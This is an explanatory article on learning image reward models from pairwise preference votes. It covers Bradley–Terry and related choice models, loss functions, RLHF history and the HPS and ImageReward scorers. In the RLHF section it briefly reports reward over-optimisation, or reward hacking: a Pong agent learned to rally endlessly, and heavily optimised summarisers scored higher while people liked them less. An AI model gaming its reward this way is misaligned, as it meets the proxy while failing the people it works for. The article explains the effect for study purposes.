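# Learning image reward models from pairwise human preference votes

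## Scores, votes and the statistics of paired choice

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. One prompt can produce thousands of different images, because each run usually starts from different random noise, and people like some of these images much more than others. An image reward model, or scorer, takes a prompt and one image and returns a number, which should be higher when people like the image more as an answer to that prompt. Developers fit the scorer to pairwise votes. In each vote, a person compares two images for the same prompt and picks one or, in some datasets, calls a tie.

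The simplest use of the score is best-of-n selection, which means generating n images for a prompt, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. A developer can also run two generators on the same list of prompts and compare their average scores, which is far cheaper than paying people to judge every new version. A third use is to train the generator to produce images that score higher. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that a scorer has to judge whether the image matches the prompt and also capture people's taste. These can differ, for example when an attractive image contains the wrong number of dogs.

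### Encoders and CLIP

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image or a prompt, into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that a program can calculate with. Inputs with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The early scorers mostly started from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built at OpenAI from a text encoder and an image encoder. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. At each training step, CLIP received a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and had to predict which text belonged to which image. Training pulled the vectors of true pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. After training, the cosine of the angle between a text vector and an image vector,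 a number between −1 and 1, measures how well the two match.

But an image can match its prompt without people liking it, so a model needs votes to learn preferences. CLIP's training data contained captions but no preferences, and when Su and colleagues used CLIP to predict the winners in a standard set of human votes, it was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Why people compare and do not rate

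When people mark single images out of ten, their scores are hard to compare because picture quality has no unit. One person's 7 is another person's 5, and the same person's 7 may drift over an afternoon. The statistician Ralph Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommends comparisons when no natural measuring scale exists. He worked on food tasting, and adds the practical reason that people judge tastes, smells and colours more easily when they face only a few samples at a time.

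A choice between two images records which is better but not by how much. If a proper measurement existed and met the usual statistical assumptions, Bradley puts the relative efficiency of comparisons at 2/π, or about 0.64, so an experimenter would need roughly 1.6 times as many judgements for the same precision. Whether comparisons are still the better choice depends on how noisy the ratings are. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which a single rating was often much noisier than a single comparison, and in which comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their own noise was low enough. A follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), derives a rule for choosing between the two methods when the noise is Gaussian. The rule depends on the two noise levels and a bound on the scores, not on the number of items or judgements.

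### From votes to scores

Statistical methods for turning choices into numbers are much older than image generators. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens twice may choose differently each time. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. In his simplest version, Case V, the impressions follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions of equal spread. The share of judgements for A over B then depends only on the distance between the two typical values, so an experimenter can calculate that distance from the share. If A wins 73% of the time, its typical value is about 0.87 standard deviations above B's.

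Bradley and his colleague Milton Terry got to nearly the same place in 1952 by a shorter route. They gave each item a positive number, its worth, and assumed that the chance of choosing an item over another is its share of their combined worth. (Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess players in 1929, as Bradley acknowledges.) Write each worth as the exponential of a score, with a for item A and b for item B, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

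P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))) = logistic(a − b).

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any gap between two scores into a probability. If image A scores 2 and image B scores 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the votes. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

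Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. The fitted worths are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Tasters chose version 2 over version 3 in 46 of 63 trials, and the fitted worths predict 43.7. Nobody in this experiment compared version 3 with version 4, but the model can still make a prediction for that pair because both versions are on the same scale. It gives version 3 a 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.14), or about 62%, chance of being chosen. An image reward model replaces the table of one number per item with a neural network that computes the score from the prompt and the image, so it can score images on which nobody has voted.

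In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the ratio to any number of options. The probability of choosing an item is its worth divided by the total worth of all the options. If each worth is written as the exponential of a score, Luce's choice rule is the softmax function of machine learning, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two options, the softmax probability of each is the logistic function of its score minus the other's.

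Thurstone's model uses normal distributions and Luce's uses ratios, but their predictions for pairs are nearly the same. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Under Luce's rule the odds multiply, 2.72 × 2.72 ≈ 7.4 to 1, so A beats C 88% of the time. Thurstone's Case V gives 89%. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that Thurstone's theory becomes exactly Luce's if the normal distribution is replaced with the double exponential, which is slightly lopsided. Scorers use Luce's logistic version mostly because it is easy to compute, and the choice seems to make little difference.

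CLIP also uses a softmax, but it first scales its cosine similarities, a step that matters for every scorer built on CLIP. Two cosine similarities differ by at most 2, so without scaling, even the largest possible gap between two candidates would give a probability of only 0.88, and real gaps are far smaller. Radford and colleagues therefore multiply the similarities by a learned factor, the temperature, which they cap at 100. At the cap, a difference of 0.01 in similarity becomes a gap of 1, which gives a probability of 0.73.

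### What the model assumes

Giving each image a single score puts everyone's preferences on one scale. Thurstone was uneasy about this when he moved from a single observer to a group, but thought it safe as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen. Bradley gives a small example of a split group. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each judge met each diet in ten comparisons. The first judge chose the pork from diet 1 once in ten, and the second chose it seven times in ten. When the votes are pooled, diet 1 has 8 wins out of 20, against 12 and 10 for the others, which suggests that neither judge had strong preferences, although both did. A scorer that returns one number per image can hide disagreement in the same way, and collecting more votes of the same kind does not fix this.

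A single scale also rules out cycles. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. Majority votes can still form a cycle, even when each voter is perfectly consistent. For example, if one voter ranks three images A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three images the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair even though each pair splits two to one.

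Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options also stay the same whatever other options are available. This assumption can fail when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a person likes a cat image and a harbour image equally, and a second cat image almost identical to the first is added. The rule now gives each image a one-third chance of being chosen, but the person would probably still pick the harbour about half the time. The assumption has no effect when only two images are shown, but it matters when someone applies a softmax to a larger set.

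The model usually fitted well in Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests. Where it failed, the cause was often an item with some characteristic that the others lacked. The basic model does not allow for ties, so Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970 each added a parameter for them. In Davidson's version, a tie is most likely when the two items have equal worth. Other extensions account for the advantage an item may get from its position in the pair.

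### What votes cannot fix

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both does not change the predicted vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as invariance to additive shifts. This is harmless in a taste test, where the experimenter can set the zero point anywhere. In image voting, however, both images in a pair share a prompt, so a different constant can be added for each prompt without changing any predicted vote. Suppose one scorer gives two castle images 2 and 1 and two dog images 7 and 6, while another gives the castles 9 and 8 and the dogs 0 and −1. Both predict the same votes, since castles are only compared with castles and dogs with dogs, but the first rates the dogs higher and the second rates the castles higher.

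Bradley's conditions for a valid experiment allow gaps in the table of comparisons if the design is connected, meaning that every group of items has at least one direct comparison with an item outside it. Votes within prompts fail this condition because they never compare images from different prompts. A neural network will still score both images of dogs and images of castles, but its architecture and starting weights, not the votes, determine how scores compare across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should test a reward model on held-out pairs, on its calibration and on its effects in use, and should not read its raw score as an absolute value.

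The constant in each prompt's scores does not affect best-of-n selection, which only compares images made for the same prompt. It also does not affect a comparison of two generators if both are given the same prompts, because each prompt's constant cancels out of the difference. If the prompts differ, the difference between the generators' average scores may reflect only the constants.

Ratings could, in principle, put groups of images that no votes connect on a common scale, and some developers have gone back to them. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, trained one scorer on pairwise votes and another on ratings from 1 to 5, using the same network architecture and a common pool of image generators, and then trained an image generator against each. They report finer texture and fewer artefacts with the ratings. They attribute this to the absolute scale,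 because a rating records how good an image is rather than only which of two is better. Their evidence consists of sample images, and the two groups of annotators also had different instructions. The raters scored visual quality and fidelity, while the voters had to put agreement with the prompt and freedom from distortion ahead of looks. The result is evidence against votes, but the difference in format may not fully explain it.

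### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

A pair of scores yields a predicted probability, and comparing it with what people did requires a measure of distance. Suppose ten people vote on a pair and seven choose A. The target distribution p is then (0.7, 0.3). Call the prediction q. The cross-entropy is

H(p, q) = −[p(A) ln q(A) + p(B) ln q(B)].

It is the average penalty when each outcome costs minus the logarithm of its predicted probability, so that an outcome with a prediction near 1 costs almost nothing and one with a prediction near 0 costs a great deal. Even a perfect prediction has a cost here, because the voters themselves split. With q equal to p the cross-entropy is 0.611, which is the entropy of p. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) subtracts that floor:

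KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p, p) = p(A) ln(p(A)/q(A)) + p(B) ln(p(B)/q(B)).

| Prediction q for (A, B) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| (0.70, 0.30) | 0.611 | 0 |
| (0.73, 0.27) | 0.613 | 0.002 |
| (0.90, 0.10) | 0.765 | 0.154 |

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. With (0.9, 0.1) as the target and (0.7, 0.3) as the prediction, the value in the last row would be 0.116 instead of 0.154. The floor depends only on the votes, so the same prediction minimises both the cross-entropy and the KL divergence. For a single vote, the target is (1, 0), the floor is zero and the cross-entropy equals the KL divergence. Scores of 2 and 1 then give a loss of 0.31 if the voter picked the higher-scoring image and 1.31 if the voter picked the other.

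## How language-model alignment learned rewards from comparisons, 2017 to 2022

The developers of image scorers took their training loss from earlier work on robots, video games and language models. That work used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a good backflip, and people cannot score the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice that training may take. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare a small sample of the attempts, fitted a reward function to their choices, and used it to score the rest.

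### Robots and video games

Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and usually answered in three to five seconds. They could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and the sum over a clip was its score. A softmax over the two scores gave the predicted probability of each choice, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The team discarded pairs that the contractor could not compare and trained the network to minimise the cross-entropy between its predictions and the remaining answers, encoded as (1, 0) for a clear choice of clip 1 and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. A tie trains the network to score the two clips equally, because the loss is lowest when the scores are equal (0.69) and rises as they separate (1.13 at a gap of 2).

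Christiano and colleagues made one change to the softmax. They assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. A predicted probability of P becomes 0.9P + 0.05, which always lies between 5% and 95%. This caps the loss from any one vote at −ln 0.05, or about 3, whereas a mistaken vote on a pair with a score gap of 10 would otherwise add about 10. A few careless answers therefore cannot shift the scores much.

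Simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 human comparisons, the program failed to get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

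The experiments also produced an early case of reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the behaviour fails to improve or gets worse. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the fitted reward captured only part of what mattered. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless volleys. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should keep comparing new clips as the program's behaviour changes.

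### From clips to text

OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that returned one number for a whole text. Labellers picked the best of four candidate texts, since offering four options makes better use of the time spent reading the prompt. The loss was the negative logarithm of the chosen text's softmax share among the four (the printed formula omits the minus sign).

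About 5,000 choices were enough to teach the model a cheerful or descriptive style, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarization went less well, and after 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned the votes correctly, and the problem was how people voted.

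Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore put much of their effort into the labelling. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers ended up agreeing with the researchers on 77% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The dataset holds 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each comparison had two options and no soft labels, so the loss for a pair took its now familiar form:

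loss = −ln logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected).

This is also the loss behind PickScore, an image scorer from 2023, whose authors wrote it as a KL divergence.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this reward to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate the human summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between training on the reward and training by imitation.

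The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary with a small edit that also made it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model was far better at detecting errors of meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8.

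### InstructGPT and its rankings

Most later work copied the version of the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained GPT-3, a model that continued text, to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked the models' answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings.

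A labeller ranked between K = 4 and K = 9 answers at a time. Every ranking contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which means 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. For each prompt, the loss is the mean over these pairs:

loss = −(2 / (K(K−1))) × Σ ln logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model gives answers A, B, C and D the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the labeller ranks them in the same order, three pairs have a gap of 1, two have a gap of 2 and one has a gap of 3, and the mean loss is 0.21. If the labeller swaps only A and B, the loss rises to 0.37. Because the loss is a mean over pairs, a ranking of nine answers carries no more weight than a ranking of four.

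Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass, improving on the training data while getting worse on new rankings. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs can update the network on the same answer eight times. The pairs are also not independent, since a labeller who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. The loss keeps falling as the gap between two answers' scores grows, so a network that has memorised an answer can keep reducing its loss by pushing that answer's score further up or down.

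The team's solution was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The network scores each answer once, the program computes the loss for every pair from those scores, and all the pairs contribute to the same update. This also takes less computation, because nine answers need nine passes through the network instead of 36, one for each pair. A batch held 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 pairs. Accuracy on new rankings improved a great deal, although the team stopped after one pass over the training data because further passes quickly led to overfitting.

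The labelling interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the team dropped tied pairs before training, losing information that the half-and-half label used in 2017 would have kept. The printed loss also doesn't account for labellers choosing at random.

The votes do not set a zero point for the rewards, so after training the team shifted them all by one constant to make the contractors' own example answers score 0 on average. Stiennon and colleagues had likewise set the mean score of the human-written summaries to 0. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model up to 19 times during a run, and they fixed both the mean and the spread of its scores to keep the scale consistent. Shifting all scores by the same constant does not make them comparable between prompts.

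Ouyang and colleagues tested how well their reward models predicted the choices of new people by splitting their labellers into five groups and training on four at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the group left out. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choices almost as well as another labeller could. The labellers were selected contractors who followed one set of instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted their models to the preferences of this group and of the researchers who instructed it, which may differ from other people's.

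### Training against the reward

In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model in small steps to raise the score. If the score were the only goal, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. The objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from a reference model, here the one that had learned to imitate the contractors' answers:

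maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training (called the policy) and π_ref the reference model. The KL term is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the policy writes. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. If an answer has become 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference, the logarithm is 10 and the penalty is 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose reward is 0.2 higher than another's wins 55% of the votes between them.

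This KL penalty differs from a KL loss for fitting a scorer. The loss trains the scorer by comparing its predicted choice between two images or answers with a human vote. The penalty applies when training the generator, while the scorer stays fixed. It compares two versions of the generator over everything they might produce, and uses no human votes. A developer can use either one without the other.

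According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style.

The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). A constant added to all the rewards for one prompt cancels out, so the zero point that the votes leave open does no harm here. But the division by β makes small differences very large. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference and whose rewards differ by 0.1. The reward model predicts that people would choose the better one 52% of the time. With β at 0.02, the ideal trained model would write it 148 times as often as the other. Real training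 stops well short of this, but the direction is clear: a slight error in the reward model can become a strong habit in the generator. (Direct preference optimisation, a later method, uses the same solution to train on the votes without a separate reward model.)

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty weight β, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the real preference fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices. A KL penalty limits this over-optimisation, but developers can't work out the right β from the formula, so they have to check the results with people.

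Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training lowered scores on some public language benchmarks, but the team recovered most of the loss by adding a third term to the objective, which rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text.

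### The pairwise loss in 2025 and 2026

The pairwise loss is still the usual way to fit a reward model that returns a number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry objective the most common one, and Fang, Han and colleagues write in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that most reward-based training from human feedback still relies on it. They object to the usual practice of reducing several people's votes to a majority label. Soft labels keep the split, but the Bradley–Terry model can express it only as a smaller gap between the scores. A seven-to-three vote becomes a gap of 0.85 whether the voters were unsure or held firm but opposing views.

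Language-model developers now also use rewards that need no votes. A program can check a maths answer against the known result or run tests on code. These checks do not help decide which of two stories is better, so for such tasks many developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes the rubric, a second judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and third criteria scores 4/6, or 0.67. A rubric can combine a word limit with a demand for vivid language, as *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out, and it shows where an answer lost marks. But rubrics extracted by a model are often redundant or even contradictory, according to *CDRRM* (2026).

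Some rubric-based methods still train on preference votes. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses pairwise preferences to train both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it, rather than to train a score directly. The reward is 1 when the judge picks the preferred answer and 0 when it does not.

Generative reward models write an assessment before giving a verdict. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a 235-billion-parameter language model to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, score each for helpfulness and then rank them. The report cites several studies in which such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and so lower the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a generative reward model to compare every pair of answers to a prompt, which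 takes a lot of computation because 16 answers make 120 pairs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead compares each answer with one fixed answer from another model, and the reward is the mean of the answer's scores on separate rubrics. The training mix also includes newly collected preference data.

Whether a written judgement is worth generating depends on the model's size and how developers use the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that reward models returning only a number outperformed generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The number-only models gained little from growing to 70 billion, while the generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. *RRC* (2026) compared the two kinds after training on the same preference data. The generative models were much better at ranking answers but brought only marginal gains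 when they supplied the score for reinforcement learning. Developers usually get that score from the probability a generative model assigns to its verdict. After long reasoning, the probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it doesn't show whether an answer won narrowly or easily. A reward model fitted with the pairwise loss returns that margin directly.

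## The first image reward models, early 2023

At the start of 2023, developers usually judged image generators with automatic measures that were not based on preference votes. The standard measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which turns images into vectors with a network trained to classify photographs and measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. A lower FID is better. Many developers also reported CLIP similarity, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the image. The aesthetic predictor from LAION, an organisation that publishes large image datasets, adds a small network to CLIP's image encoder to estimate how people would rate an image's looks from 1 to 10.

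FID is computed over a whole set of images, so it can't rank two individual images. Neither FID nor the aesthetic predictor takes the prompt as input. CLIP similarity does depend on the prompt, but a portrait of a pianist with six fingers on one hand may still score well.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested these measures in *Human Preference Score*, using choices that users of an image generator had made among images for the same prompt. To calculate FID, they searched LAION's collection for real images that matched the users' prompts. The chosen images scored 38.2 and the rejected ones 37.7 (lower is better), so FID hardly separated the two groups and gave the rejected images a slightly better score. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network behind FID responds more to texture than to shape and so misses malformed limbs. The network was also trained on photographs, while the users asked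 for things like oil portraits and digital art of cyborgs.

CLIP and the aesthetic predictor did only slightly better. On 5,000 choices, mostly among four images, the aesthetic predictor matched the user's pick 31.4% of the time and CLIP 32.9%, compared with 26.1% for random guessing. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, yet it was almost as accurate as CLIP, which compares the prompt with the image. This suggests that looks mattered a good deal to these users.

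### Good-or-bad labels

One of the first attempts to learn an image reward from people used ratings of single images rather than comparisons. For *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (February 2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues wrote 2,700 simple prompts, such as "two blue dogs in the forest", and generated about 27,500 images with the open generator Stable Diffusion. Labellers marked each image good or bad according to whether it matched the prompt. They marked 70% of the images good when the prompt specified a colour, but only 34% when it specified a number of objects.

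The reward model took CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the image and returned a number. Training minimised the squared difference between that number and the label, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. An output of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 if the label is good and 0.64 if it is bad. If labellers mark 70% of a certain kind of image good, an output of 0.7 minimises the loss for that kind. The scores have the same meaning for every prompt, which votes between images for the same prompt cannot provide.

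Lee and colleagues also added a second loss. For an image labelled good, a program changed the prompt, for example from "red dog" to "green dog". They then used a softmax over the original and altered prompts to train the network to score the original highest. This helped the reward model perform better on images and prompts not in its training data.

Good-or-bad labels suit prompts like these because a labeller can check the image by counting the dogs. Lee and colleagues expected rankings to be more useful for artistic or open-ended prompts, where the labeller has no clear criterion. The two scorers that followed in March and April 2023 dealt with such prompts and learned from comparisons.

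### HPS: one choice among up to four images

Wu and colleagues called their scorer the Human Preference Score, or HPS (now often called HPS v1, since a second version followed in June). They found their data on Discord, a chat platform, where people were using Stable Diffusion through a bot. A user typed a prompt, the bot replied with several images, and the user sent one back for refinement. The team downloaded the chat history and counted the image sent back as the preferred one. This gave them 25,205 choices by 2,659 users. Of these choices, 23,722 were among four images, 953 among three and 530 among two.

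Collecting choices this way required no annotators, but nobody had asked the users to pick their favourite image. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise, since a user might send back a flawed image because it looked easy to improve. They also warn that active Discord users are a narrow group, and that many of their prompts contain phrasing that experienced users have tuned to get better results from Stable Diffusion.

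HPS uses the same architecture as CLIP, in the large version called ViT-L/14, which cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The score is

HPS = 100 × cos(image vector, prompt vector).

Wu and colleagues multiply by 100 to make the numbers easier to read. They describe the training in words only, as raising the prompt's similarity to the chosen image and lowering its similarity to the others. The usual way to do this is a softmax over all the images shown, and they print that formula for a later step, in which they select images for tuning a generator:

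P(image i) = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j).

Here s is the HPS, and the sum covers every image for the prompt. Suppose four images have cosines of 0.21, 0.20, 0.195 and 0.19, so their scores are 21, 20, 19.5 and 19. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08. The loss is −ln 0.58, or 0.55, if the user chose the first image, and 1.55 if the user chose the second.

Training changes each score in proportion to the error in its probability. When the user chose the second image, which had a probability of 0.21, its score should rise in proportion to 0.79 (1 minus 0.21), and the other three scores should fall in proportion to their probabilities of 0.58, 0.13 and 0.08. Most of the total decrease is in the score of the image that the scorer wrongly ranked first. The choice contains no information about how the user would have ranked the three rejected images.

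Wu and colleagues trained only the last 10 layers of the image encoder and the last 6 of the text encoder, for a single pass over 20,205 choices. They padded the images to a square instead of cropping them at random, because keeping the original proportions worked better.

On the 5,000 held-out choices, HPS found the user's pick 43.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the original CLIP and 42.0% for human participants. A scorer can beat individual people at this task because it can learn what most people like, while each person's choices also reflect their own tastes. If 70% of people prefer image A to image B, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a scorer that always picks A agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

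HPS also worked on images from another generator. Wu and colleagues showed people 398 pairs of images, each with one from Stable Diffusion and one from OpenAI's DALL·E. The participants agreed with one another 63.5% of the time. HPS agreed with them 61.5% of the time, and CLIP 56.8%. HPS depended more than CLIP on how an image looked and less on whether it matched the prompt.

### ImageReward: trained annotators and full rankings

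In April 2023, Xu, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI released a scorer trained on more carefully collected data. They argued in *ImageReward* (2023) that choices scraped from online users follow no consistent standard. They selected 10,000 varied prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of user-written prompts, with four to nine existing images for each. They hired annotators through a professional company, and candidates had to pass a test of how often they agreed with the researchers.

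Annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, and ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies. They then sorted the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings. When criteria conflicted, the written instructions usually required annotators to put fidelity and harmlessness above the match with the prompt, so the rankings reflect the researchers' priorities as well as the annotators' taste.

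After two months, the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. Only one annotator ranked the images for each prompt, although inspectors checked the work. Two images in the same slot are tied and give no pair. Nine images form 36 possible pairs, but the five slots hold only two images each, so at least four pairs are tied, leaving at most 32.

### How one ranking becomes six pairs

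Xu and colleagues trained the scorer with the pairwise loss from language-model alignment, −ln logistic(score of the better image − score of the worse image). They illustrate the method with four images for a prompt that asks for a painting of an ocean with clouds and birds. The annotator ranks the images A, B, C, D, and the scorer gives them 0.6, 0.3, −1.4 and −2.0. Xu and colleagues print only the ranking and the scores, but the rest follows from the formula:

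| Pair | Score gap | Predicted chance of the annotator's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| A over C | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| A over D | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| B over C | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| B over D | 2.3 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| C over D | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The mean loss is 0.24. About two thirds of the total loss comes from the two close pairs, A–B and C–D, so training mostly widens the score gaps within those pairs.

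As with InstructGPT's rankings, the six pairs from a ranking of four images carry less information than six separate votes. If six people each voted on a different pair, their votes could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but one annotator's ranking can produce only 24 of these, because the other 40 contain a cycle. A ranking of four images therefore carries at most as much information as 4.6 yes-or-no answers, and a ranking of nine, which contains 36 pairs, at most as much as 18.5.

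Pairs from the same ranking also share the annotator's mistakes. If the annotator overlooks an extra leg in image B, the mistake affects all three pairs that include B. ImageReward's 136,892 pairs come from 8,878 rankings, about 15 pairs per ranking, so the dataset contains far fewer independent judgments than pairs.

### The Plackett–Luce alternative

The Plackett–Luce model gives a probability to the whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best image, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice follows Luce's rule, so with a, b, c and d for the four scores,

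P(A, B, C, D) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c) + exp(d)) × exp(b) / (exp(b) + exp(c) + exp(d)) × exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(d)).

For the scores above, this is 0.51 × 0.78 × 0.65, or about 0.26, and the loss is −ln 0.26, or 1.35. The first factor is the softmax for a single choice among four images, as in the Discord data. With only two images, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Multiplying the six probabilities in the table as though the pairs were independent gives 0.23 instead of 0.26. The Plackett–Luce probabilities of the 24 possible rankings sum to one, but the products of pair probabilities sum to less because treating the pairs as independent assigns some probability to cycles, which no ranking can contain.

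Splitting rankings into pairs still recovers the right scores if there are enough data. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) proves this for rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce model and connect the items well enough. The result holds because, under this model, the chance that A ranks above B is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, however many other items are in the ranking. The method therefore models each pair correctly and ignores only the dependence between pairs.

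Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared that loss, which splits each ranking into pairs as InstructGPT did, with the full ranking likelihood. The estimates from both converge to the true scores, but with many rankings, those from the full likelihood vary less. The proof assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as if a developer trained only the last layer of the network. ImageReward's training changed deeper layers too, so the result may not carry over fully.

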